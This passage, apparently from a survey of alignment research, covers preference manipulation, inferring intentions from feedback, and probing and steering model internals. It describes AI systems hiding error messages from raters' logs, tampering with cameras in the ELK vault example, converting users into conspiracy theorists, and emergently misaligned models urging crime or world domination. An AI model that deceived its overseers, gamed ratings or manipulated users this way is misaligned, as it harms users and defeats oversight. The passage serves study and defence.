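In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores doing nothing at 10 and seeing the conspiracy content at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the content at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his original state. The totals over three days depend on whether they are calculated with the original Bob's scores or the conspiracy theorist's.

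| Whose scores count | Never show the content | Show it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start, throughout | 30 | −300 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist, throughout | −300 | 300 |

A system that adds up each day's satisfaction will convert Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Converting him lowers total satisfaction by 100 on the first day, but the second day makes up the loss, and from the third day the total is higher than if he had been left alone. Using Bob's original scores prevents this. But if Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned his preferences, the same method would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever stopped.

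We can't tell from the mathematics of Bob's case whether the original Bob is the right judge. Carroll and colleagues show this with a second case that has exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has energy. Many people would side with the later Diana, even though the original Bob may seem the obvious judge in his case. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description might include whatever makes the difference, but they expect it to be very hard to elicit and represent everything relevant.

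They compare eight ways of choosing whose scores count, and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Judging everything by the person's final state does particularly badly, because it rewards converting Bob even if the system acts only once. They think standard training on human ratings resembles this method, since raters judge a reply after reading it, and that the resemblance may help explain why models flatter people.

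*Static vs dynamic alignment* argues that it is better to align a system with what a person wants now than with what they wanted during training. This avoids serving outdated wishes. But, as with the plan to talk Joan out of her photographs, it protects Bob only if the system judges its whole plan by what he wants today.

Kanwal and Tran think some influence is unavoidable and would limit how a system may change a person. One limit they propose is that the person must endorse what happened when looking back at the end. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse it, so protecting him would depend on their separate limits on manipulation.

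### Fixing the intention before the outcome

An intention that shifts over time also makes it easy to assign blame unfairly. Suppose the museum's system removes the entries for lost objects, the auditors notice, and the director says she never meant that. She may be right, but she might also have been happy with the result if the auditors hadn't noticed.

Großmann argues that people must specify the relevant intention independently of the outcome. "Intention" can refer to an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed, and nobody can observe it directly. If people choose among these meanings after something has gone wrong, they can call almost any harm unintended. "Misalignment" then means failure in general, and no test could show that a system was aligned.

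Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system might reasonably have counted as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would be misaligned in retrospect under a standard based on consequences. He prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known beforehand.

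This fits Christiano's definition, which concerns what a system is trying to do, not how things turn out. But it is awkward for constructed preferences, because if the director had no view about lost objects, the system can't have violated one. The system could be called misaligned only if it went against something she had settled earlier, such as a standing wish that nobody remove records without asking her.

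### What is settled anyway

Großmann concludes that alignment is fundamentally underspecified, although he accepts that systems can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A person's wishes can also be definite on some points but not others. The director wants misspelt names corrected and doesn't want the catalogue wiped, even if she doesn't know whether a broken vase should have one entry or two. *Giving AIs safe motivations* similarly argues that the behaviours that most worry safety researchers would flagrantly contradict most reasonable instructions. These behaviours are sabotage, harming people, trying to take over the world and self-exfiltration (a system copying itself out of its developers' control).

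Carroll and colleagues offer a way to make this precise. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

*EU*<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ *EU*<sub>θ</sub>(doing nothing) for every reachable θ,

where *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total reward by the standards of θ. The policy must be at least as good as inaction from every point of view that the person could come to have. It doesn't require a complete ranking or a decision about which self is the true one. Correcting the misspelt names would probably pass.

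The test is very cautious. Only inaction passes for Bob and Diana, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the test would often lead to inaction in real situations. It also gets stricter as systems become more persuasive, because a system that could persuade the director of almost any view would have to satisfy all of those views. Counting only the views she could reach without manipulation would allow more actions, but somebody would have to decide what counts as manipulation. Inaction can also be harmful, since the auditors will arrive on Friday even if the system does nothing.

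When the principal's wishes are only partly settled, there is still an option between extrapolated volition and failure. A system could act where her wishes are settled, ask where they aren't, and try not to push her towards an answer. The critic considers this option but has no clear picture of its limits, and neither Herd nor Carroll and colleagues provide one. The limits matter more for powerful systems, which can do things that nobody has yet had a chance to want or reject.

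## Whether feedback can reveal the principal's intention

The museum director wants correct spellings and doesn't want the catalogue wiped, but a system has to learn this from what she says and does, which may be consistent with several different wishes. Statisticians call something identifiable if enough data of the available kind would single out its true value. If the director's intention is not identifiable from her feedback, collecting more of the same feedback won't single it out. A system could respond to every correction she made and still have the wrong goal.

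### Caring about things nobody sees

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* describes an AI system that tries to find out what a man wants by showing him pictures from different possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country he rarely hears about. He would hate that world if he knew, but the pictures don't show the killing, so he ranks it alongside the others. When a picture shows a mass grave, it probably comes from a news report. He ranks that world low, and the system could conclude that he wants mass killings kept out of the news.

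The man's rankings depend on what he thinks is happening, but his wishes concern what is actually happening, including things he has to infer, such as whether a smiling stranger is really happy. Better reasoning wouldn't remove the problem. Wentworth considers an idealised person who draws perfect conclusions from her evidence and always chooses accordingly. Her choices still depend only on her estimates, and an observer couldn't learn from them how much she values things her choices can't affect, such as the happiness of people she will never meet or influence.

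The system could describe its possible actions and ask the man to rank those instead. He would then have to predict their consequences, which he may be unable to do. He might lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a premodern thinker would have with genetic engineering.

The man may also care about something that doesn't exist. If he wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what it would mean to give him what he wants. A machine that adopts his model of the world will share his mistakes, but its own model may contain nothing that corresponds to his wish. Wentworth thinks that concepts such as "tree" are safer, because even an alien could notice the pattern they refer to. Most requests to an assistant involve concepts of this safer kind, such as "flight" and "photograph". The difficulty is more serious for a system that makes plans its principal has no concepts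 for.

### The same choices and opposite wishes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a system that knew exactly what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what she wanted from that knowledge alone.

They describe a person with a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do. The planner includes all of her good sense and all of her biases. An observer sees only the policy, so any pair that satisfies

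*p*(*R*) = π

fits the observations perfectly.

Victor, for example, can have tea or coffee every morning and always takes tea. At least three pairs fit.

| How Victor chooses | Value of tea | Value of coffee | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| He picks whatever has the highest value | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| He picks whatever has the lowest value | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| He takes tea regardless of the values | 0 | 0 | Tea |

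The same construction works for any behaviour, however complicated. An observer can give the value 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, reverse both the values and the planner, or make the planner ignore the values. A planner that ignores values is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone doesn't rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

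Scientists often choose the simplest of the hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. If a program outputs the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour, adding a short instruction to apply that pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the three kinds of pair in the table. Each of these therefore needs a program at most a few instructions longer than the simplest pair's, so a preference for simplicity can't exclude it.

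Simplicity doesn't favour the true reward function over its opposite either. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π,

and writing two minus signs adds almost nothing to the program. So the system has no reason to prefer the hypothesis that Victor likes tea to the hypothesis that he hates it and reliably gets what he hates.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could be invented to give the true pair the shortest possible name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the three in the table. It would have to include many precise facts about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this only as a conjecture, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because the true reward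 function and its opposite are about equally simple.

The argument also applies to what people say. Victor's saying "I prefer tea" is also behavior, and a planner that always works against his wishes would make him say it. Nobody would believe this about Victor, because we assume that people usually pursue and report what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative assumptions and argue that they can't come from observation alone. People often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

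### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Designers usually get around this problem by assuming a model of how people choose. In a common one, people tend to pick the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−β(value of A − value of B)</sup>),

where β measures how reliable the person is. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what would remain unknown if such a model were exactly right and the data were unlimited.

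Some of the remaining differences are harmless. Doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. Potential shaping changes when rewards arrive, but not which actions are best. For example, a walker might gain a point whenever she enters a park and lose one whenever she leaves, with an adjustment if later rewards count for less. Other differences matter in some circumstances.

| Kind of data | What remains unknown | When it affects the best action |
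|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of stretches of behaviour, with mistakes that follow the formula | The value of steps that cannot happen | If those steps become possible |
| Comparisons of complete runs, with mistakes that follow the formula | Potential shaping, and the value of steps that no run can reach | If the environment changes |
| Comparisons without mistakes | At least the overall scale, and sometimes how much better one option is than another | If outcomes are uncertain |
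| Actions of someone whose mistakes follow a similar formula | Potential shaping, and how an action's value divides among its possible outcomes | If the probabilities of those outcomes change |

Comparisons without mistakes reveal less because they show only how the director ranks the outcomes. Suppose she would rather have the catalogue finished today than on Friday, and on Friday than next month. The system can use a method that is certain to finish on Friday, or one that is equally likely to finish today or next month. Her ranking doesn't show which method she would prefer, because it doesn't show how much worse next month is.

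If her mistakes followed the formula, they would supply the missing information. If β is 1 and she picks today over Friday 73 per cent of the time, today is worth about 1 more than Friday. If she picks Friday over next month 95 per cent of the time, Friday is worth about 3 more than next month. The values could then be 4, 3 and 0, so the gamble is worth 2 on average and the certain method is worth 3. But this calculation needs many repetitions of each comparison and relies heavily on the exact pattern of her mistakes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to follow such a model perfectly.

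The last row of the table matters when a system learns in one environment and acts in another. Say the director always uses a courier who delivers half of her parcels the next day and half a week later. The system might infer from her choices that using this courier is worth 5 to her on average. But she could value next-day delivery at 10 and late delivery at 0, or the other way round. If the courier starts delivering 90 per cent of parcels the next day, the service is worth 9 to her in the first case and 1 in the second. If a rival service is worth 4, the system should keep the courier in the first case and switch in the second.

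The principal's choices so far don't show that she prefers prompt delivery, though we would assume she does. Skalse and colleagues prove that when this kind of uncertainty remains and the new environment differs enough from the old one, what the system has learned may place essentially no limits on the values it uses there. Asking her to compare actual deliveries would settle whether she prefers prompt ones. More generally, combining kinds of data that leave different gaps reduces the uncertainty, though Skalse and colleagues find that in a fixed environment most kinds leave similar gaps.

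### A rater who sees only the log

To compare actual deliveries, the director has to know when they arrived. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when raters see only part of what they are judging. In one example, an AI assistant installs software while a woman reads a log of the results. The assistant can redirect error messages so they never appear in the log.

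Consider two hypotheses about her: she wants no errors, or she wants no visible errors. If she takes the log at face value, both predict a good rating whenever the log is clean and a bad rating whenever it contains an error. A system can compare the hypotheses with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the rating if she wants no errors ÷ probability of the rating if she wants no visible errors).

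The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here it equals 1 for every rating, so multiplying by it changes nothing. If the system began 70 per cent sure that she wanted no errors, it will still be 70 per cent sure after a million ratings.

The system could learn more from a single rating if she saw the complete record of a run with a hidden error. Suppose she would rate that run badly with a probability of 95 per cent if she wants no errors, and 5 per cent if she minds only visible ones. A bad rating would then multiply the odds that she wants no errors by 19, raising the system's confidence from 70 to about 98 per cent.

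A suspicious rater's feedback could also reveal whether she wants no errors or only no visible errors, even if she sees nothing extra. If she wants no errors and thinks a clean log may conceal one, she will rate some clean logs lower. Someone who cared only about visible errors would have no reason to do so. In the example, the assistant learns to hide errors if the woman thinks an empty log is sufficiently unlikely to conceal a failed installation.

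Lang and colleagues prove that when training on such ratings finds the wrong policy, that policy differs from the one that is best for the rater in at least one of two ways. It makes her overestimate its results more, or it gives up real value to stop her underestimating them. They compare the second failure to a doctoral student in a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time planning, but instead spends the whole hour showing how much work there was.

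Raters have made this kind of mistake in practice. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an experiment in which developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People judged the hand's attempts by video and sometimes approved when it was in front of the ball without grasping it.

### Modelling what the rater believes

Lang and Forré propose treating a rating as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. If she believed the hand had grasped the ball, her approval is good evidence that she likes grasping, even though the hand never grasped it.

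In Lang and Forré's model, a person's rating of a clip adds up the features she believes are present, each multiplied by how much she likes it. If she gives 5 to a clip she thinks shows a grasp, and 2 to a clip she thinks shows a grasp followed by a drop, a drop must be worth −3 to her. This inference works even if she is wrong about both clips, as long as the system has an accurate model of what she believed. But if she never believes that a clip contains a drop, her ratings can't show how much she would mind one. Lang and Forré prove that the uncertainty about her values disappears when her beliefs cover, in a sense they define with linear algebra, every combination of features that can occur.

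In other cases, even a perfect model of her beliefs isn't enough. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors. Say she thinks that the assistant wasn't suppressing errors in 90 per cent of successful installations and was in the other 10 per cent, and her ratings show that a success is worth 10 to her. Those ratings require only that

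0.9 × value of success without suppression + 0.1 × value of success with suppression = 10.

Success could be worth 10 whether or not the assistant suppresses errors. It could also be worth 0 without suppression and 100 with it, in which case the assistant should always suppress errors. The ratings fit both possibilities equally well.

Lang and colleagues call the set of remaining differences the ambiguity. In their second example, the assistant decides how much detail to put in the log. The ambiguity vanishes there because the value of a run must equal the sum of the values of its stages, which rules out the alternatives. They also ran four tests with simulated raters. Ordinary training never found the best action, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it three times. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would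 remain.

### Asking the system what happened

If people can't see what happened, they might train the system to tell them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes video from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera so that everything looks normal.

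To predict the video correctly in these cases, the predictor must somehow represent the interference. Developers could therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" But they can train the reporter only on situations where people know the answers.

Two very different reporters would do equally well. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the reporter could use this to work out whether the diamond is in the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that.

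When people answer correctly, both reporters give the same answers as they do, so training measures the same error for each. The data again have a likelihood ratio of 1, as with errors and visible errors. When a plan is clever enough to fool people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the training data favor the human simulator, which scores better by reproducing them.

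The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. This is closely related to Wentworth's problem. *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds the worry that if developers search for any mapping between the two models, they will get the human simulator.

Some proposals aim to make training favor the direct translator even when the answers match. One would reward reporters whose answers vary more. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video. Its answers would vary without being more truthful, and where simulating a person is much easier than translating, this strategy would also be easier than translating.

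Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for any plausible case in which a method fails, so these counterexamples show what might happen rather than what training would usually produce. They also find it plausible that translation would be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on. If so, training might succeed, but the success would come from a tendency in the learning process, since people's answers don't favour either reporter.

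### Better assumptions and richer feedback

Despite their result, Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient to infer what people want. Assuming that Victor gets what he wants more often than not would rule out the hypothesis that he hates tea. A system could also start by treating people as roughly rational and then adjust for their systematic mistakes. Lang and colleagues offer some encouragement by proving that, if no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors in a system's model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the values it infers.

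But more accurate predictions of behaviour don't necessarily mean better assumptions. All three accounts of Victor predict his choice of drink perfectly. Somebody has to decide which departures from rationality count as mistakes and which reflect what a person wants. In an assistance game, that decision is part of the model of how a person with each possible set of wishes would act. Two machines with different models could see the same woman give the same answer and learn different things about what she wants. So designers who rely on feedback still have to specify in advance how the machine interprets it, or trust training to produce a good interpretation.

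Richer feedback can break some ties, as the complete record did for the woman reading the log. Developers could combine many quick ratings with a few thorough inspections. But an inspection helps only if the record is complete and the inspector understands it. Lang and Forré point out that someone can read every line of an attempted proof without being able to tell whether it is correct. Extra cameras would help protect the diamond, but Christiano and colleagues worry that sufficiently sophisticated plans could defeat them, and would rather not keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

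*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model which level applies. The aim is for the deployed model to behave as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This relies on the model generalizing as its developers intend. Going from careless judges to careful ones might teach it what is true, or what a more careful human would believe. The training data would distinguish these only if some of the judges could see past appearances that would fool a careful person.

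### What happened when models asked

The obvious way to find out what somebody wants is to ask, and Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested how well this works for language models in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*. In their example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. Instead, it pays immediately from her current account, and she is charged overdraft fees. Asking her first could have prevented this.

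The experiment used 500 generated planning problems in five standard settings, such as stacking blocks or directing rovers. Each imaginary user had between two and six goals, but the robot's instructions omitted at least one of them. The user also had false beliefs about the starting situation. A language model received the robot's instructions, descriptions of the user's and the robot's views of the situation, and the plan that the user expected the robot to follow. The model had to list all of the user's goals without adding any others.

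None of the models asked a question unprompted. This is only weak evidence that they wouldn't ask a real user, because the instructions told them to name the goals. Sikes and Sreedharan then told three of the models to ask questions. Some asked directly about the goals, and others asked about clues in the plan. For example, when a plan included preparing a camera to take a photograph, they asked whether the user wanted that photograph. Another language model, given the complete list of goals, played the user and answered.

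The results were mixed. With otherwise identical wording, the answers raised the share of block problems the Gemma model got completely right from 13 to 42 per cent. On the rover problems, they lowered the Qwen model's score from 52 to 37 per cent. The best-performing prompt overall didn't involve questions.

One problem was that the models often listed goals the user didn't have. Across the five settings, Qwen did this in 11 per cent of its answers when it had asked no questions, and in 36 per cent when it had asked some. The simulated user also gave bad answers. Sometimes it listed the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes it mixed false statements with correct ones. It also sometimes replied that there were no goals beyond those on the user's list, even though the robot had never had access to that list. Real users might give clearer answers, or worse ones. The models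 were fairly small, so larger ones may ask better questions and make better use of the answers.

Even so, Sikes and Sreedharan could tell which answers had helped only because, like the trainers of the Minecraft assistants, they already knew the true goals. An assistant with a real user has to decide how far to rely on what the user says. If the bank's customer replies "pay it the usual way", the chatbot must assume that she remembers how she usually pays and means the same thing by "usual". These assumptions are sensible, and follow-up questions can test some of them. But as with the museum director, the system eventually has to stop asking and accept what she says.

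### Help from other AI systems

AI systems may help people judge more accurately. A second system could read thousands of lines of log and point out a command that suppresses errors, and the woman could then check that line herself. This could change her ratings in cases where "no errors" and "no visible errors" would otherwise predict the same ratings.

Lang and Forré suggest using large general-purpose models differently, to represent what a rater believes. Their method requires only that the model's internal features include enough information to reconstruct the concepts she uses by a linear calculation, in a way that matches her beliefs about what she saw. It doesn't assume that anyone can write those concepts down. They present this as a preliminary proposal and haven't tested it on real raters. Evidence that the model's features are adequate would have to come from something other than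 the ratings.

Lang and colleagues also consider letting people question the system that did the work. This might remove the need to model the person's beliefs, but the developers would have to find out what the system believes and translate it into human concepts, which brings back the choice between the two reporters. *Prizes for ELK proposals* points out that explanation may not help people enough, because training may give a model kinds of understanding that people couldn't reach through any inquiry they could follow, even with similar computing resources.

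The developers also need a reason to trust the helper. If they trained it on people's ratings of its criticisms, it may have learned to find errors in general or only those that people recognise, and the ratings can't distinguish the two when people would miss the error. Another system could check the helper, but if it had the same training, its agreement would be weak evidence. The developers could learn more by planting errors and seeing whether the helper found them. To rely on that test, they would have to assume that a helper that finds planted errors will also find and report errors that nobody knows how to plant.

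## What has been found inside current models

A model that finds errors in general can earn the same ratings as one that finds only the errors people recognise. The difference would have to be inside the model, and researchers with access to the weights can now look for such differences. Their results bear on three claims of increasing strength: that a model represents what its principal wants, that this representation can drive its behaviour, and that the model is disposed to act on it without intervention.

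The weaker claims can be true when the strongest is false. An experimenter might get Joan's copy of the model to delete her duplicates by amplifying its representation of her wish, even if it would otherwise sort her photographs by year.

### Reading what a sender wants

Kwon tested the weakest claim directly by probing for whether a sender wanted recognition or criticism. The probe scored 100 per cent on phrasings it had not been trained on, compared with 48 per cent for a classifier that used only which words occurred.

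The probe's accuracy was 74 per cent at layer 6 of the 36-layer model and first reached 100 per cent at layer 24. Kwon takes the rise as a sign that the model infers what the sender wants as it processes the message. When the wording revealed the answer, the probe was 100 per cent accurate from layer 6 onwards.

The probe may instead have learned to detect requests, because the senders who wanted criticism asked for it ("be blunt") while many of the others asked for nothing. So Kwon wrote a second set in which every sender asked for either criticism or a little celebration. The probe was still right 90 to 100 per cent of the time in four models, though the word classifier also improved, to 69 per cent.

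In a harder version, the sender implied a wish without stating it. For example, mentioning that a birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother suggests that the sender wants appreciation, while mentioning that it is going in a portfolio suggests that they want scrutiny. Probes identified the implied wish 87 to 95 per cent of the time across six models, and 93 per cent of the time in a seventh with 32 billion parameters, compared with 65 per cent for the word classifier.

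Messages about birthday presents are also warmer than messages about portfolios, so the probe might have been detecting warmth. To check, Kwon trained it only on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. It was right 83 per cent of the time in one model and 63 per cent in another, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Warmth could therefore still explain much of what the probe detected in the second model.

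The result for stated wishes is more robust. It held in all six models, which came from four families, and at 99 per cent in the base versions of two of them. But a base model has no principal. It represents what the writer of a message wants for much the same reason that it represents what David and Linda want in a story about a job reference. The experiment could not distinguish a probe for "what the writer wants" from a probe for "what my principal wants", because every message had a single sender, who was also the person the model was supposed to serve.

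Separating them would require messages that contain two people's wishes. For example, Joan might forward a note in which her neighbour asks for blunt criticism of his birdhouse, and ask for help writing a kind reply. A model with a pointer to its principal should represent both wishes but treat only Joan's as a reason to act.

### Changing what the model does

Editing the Sokoban network's activations changed its plans, and Kwon's steering shows that something similar is possible with a sender's wish. The table gives the share of replies that respected a wish for recognition, across 60 messages per model.

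| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

In the first three models, the improvement is too large to plausibly be due to chance in which messages Kwon chose. The other three models had little room to improve.

Any large enough push might change how often a model offers feedback, so Kwon compared the learned direction with 48 random ones of the same size. Each direction's score was the number of messages, out of 24, that drew feedback when the model was pushed towards criticism, minus the number when it was pushed towards recognition. The learned direction scored 14 in one model and 16 in another, while the best random directions scored 13 and 15. Most random directions scored far lower, so the effect is probably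 specific to the learned direction, but the one-point margin makes this less certain.

Steering does not necessarily work at the layer where a probe works best. In the smallest Qwen model, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering there left the share of respectful replies at 67 per cent, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100 per cent. The same gap might appear for information that models use perfectly well, so it does not establish that the model represents the wish but fails to use it. Kwon makes this point but did not run the comparison that would settle the question.

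A more serious problem appeared when Kwon applied the same steering towards recognition to models reading messages that asked for criticism. In the two Qwen models that steering had helped most, the share of replies offering feedback fell from 77 to 7 per cent and from 80 to 12 per cent. In the Llama model it fell from 68 to 42 per cent. The steering made the models behave as if everybody wanted recognition, which looks like alignment when the sender does want it.

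Steering also failed completely for another wish. People who describe a difficulty may want either support or a solution, and probes could tell which with 71 to 86 per cent accuracy when the context only implied it. But steering along the direction the probes found changed the replies no more than steering in random directions did. A model can therefore represent a wish in a form that a probe can read but that nobody has yet found a way to use.

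One independent researcher did all of this work, using mostly templated messages. The steering results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and only the results for the probe and the unsteered replies extend to 32 billion. In the smallest model, the effect of steering faded as replies got longer. The companies that make the most capable models don't let outsiders read the models' activations, so it is unknown whether the same pattern holds in those models.

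### Directions for a general character

Developers studying their own larger models have mostly looked for something broader than a wish about one message. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside OpenAI's GPT-4o when narrow training has broad effects. Betley and colleagues had found that training the model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues got the same result by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

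To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the training that made it misaligned, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and tested the effect of adding or subtracting each one. Ten features stood out because adding each to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced them.

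The strongest feature, called the toxic persona, is most active in ordinary text on the speech of morally questionable characters. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters while learning to predict text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

Among the models Wang and colleagues examined, the change in the toxic persona feature separated the misaligned ones from the rest without error. The feature also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. In this case, 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the rate of misaligned answers down to 0.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues point out that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for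 and were comparing a model before and after brief training. Audits for hidden objectives have neither advantage.

Anthropic's persona vectors, also from 2025, don't need a sparse autoencoder. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. The vector is the model's average activation over replies that show the trait minus its average over replies that don't. Developers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait or monitor it to see whether the trait is emerging. Later work built ten such vectors, two for each of the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality, and found that they could be combined.

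A difference between averages failed to steer Kwon's models at the layer where the probe worked best. This is only one comparison, but it may mean that a lasting trait is easier to isolate than a wish specific to one conversation.

In the most thorough follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, compared with almost none after training on good advice. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved model could cause more misalignment than the training had. In the largest model, adding a feature associated with attempts to unlock an "evil" mode produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time.

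That was the extreme case, and only about a fifth of the features selected as likely candidates induced any misalignment. In the three models where selected features were compared with random ones, the selected features produced misaligned answers 2 to 5 per cent of the time on average, against 0.2 per cent or less for the random ones. Subtracting a feature lowered the rate of misaligned answers to about 1 per cent in some misaligned models, but the features that best induced misalignment were not always the ones that reversed it.

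The features also differed in the kind of misconduct they produced. In one model, the same question led to declarations about ruling the world with one feature, lectures on how men and women ought to behave with another, and calls for mass mobilisation with a third. Wang and colleagues had found similar variety in GPT-4o. The toxic persona made the model recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, while a feature for satire could make it give false answers. Neither study found a single feature that controlled every kind of misalignment.

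Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably produce misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The question-and-answer format may matter because the model uses it when acting as an assistant.

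### Somebody's intent or a style of conduct

These features clearly affect behaviour, but it is much less clear that they relate to a particular principal. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts, regardless of what the user wants. A model could pass all 44 test questions and then delete Victor's photographs because it hadn't checked whether he wanted to keep them.

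A model could also fail the test while doing exactly what its user asked. The toxic persona feature is very active on jailbreaks in which the user tells the model to play a character without restrictions. A model that complies is doing what the user wants and what its developers don't want, so whether it is aligned depends on which of them is the principal. The feature is the same direction in the activations either way, so it can't by itself show whether the model is aligned with a particular principal.

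A better test would use the case of Joan and Victor. If researchers think a direction makes a model act on its principal's wishes, they could strengthen it in both copies after each has learned what its owner wants. Joan's copy should then become more likely to delete the duplicates, and Victor's more likely to leave them alone. A direction that favoured deleting, sorting or being nice would help at most one of them. Kwon's experiment with people who had asked for criticism came close to this test, and the steering failed it. The studies of persona features did not test this because they never varied what the user wanted.

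General character may still matter. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training weakened features connected with refusing, showing empathy and being an assistant, and that strengthening some of these features could make a misaligned model behave well again. A character that serves whoever it is talking to might be quite close to the general disposition that the pointer view requires. Although the experiments show that strengthening such features reduces malicious answers, they don't show that it makes a model more faithful to one user's wishes than to another's, or more willing to be corrected.

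### A reward function in the probabilities

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a bolder claim that a language model already contains a standard for judging replies, so developers don't need to collect new human ratings to train one. The paper derives this standard from the scores a model gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an expert's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. One version looks for a score *Q* for every token *a* in every context *s*, and assumes that the expert chooses tokens with probability

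*e*<sup>*Q*(*s*, *a*)/α</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *e*<sup>*Q*(*s*, *b*)/α</sup>,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens *b*, and α measures how random the expert's choices are. The best scores are those that make the expert's actual choices as probable as possible. But training a language model to predict text does the same thing, with the people who wrote the text as the experts. So a trained model's scores are already a solution.

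Writing *V*(*s*) for α log Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *e*<sup>*Q*(*s*, *b*)/α</sup>, which measures how promising a context is overall, the reward for a token is its score minus the *V* of the context it leads to. When the rewards for a whole reply are added up, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

total reward = α log(probability of the reply) + *V*(prompt).

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so the reply the model was more likely to write gets the higher reward. If α is 1 and the model would write one reply 2 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, their rewards differ by log 2, or about 0.69. The usual formula for human comparisons then predicts that people will prefer the first reply two times in three, which is its share of the two replies' combined probability.

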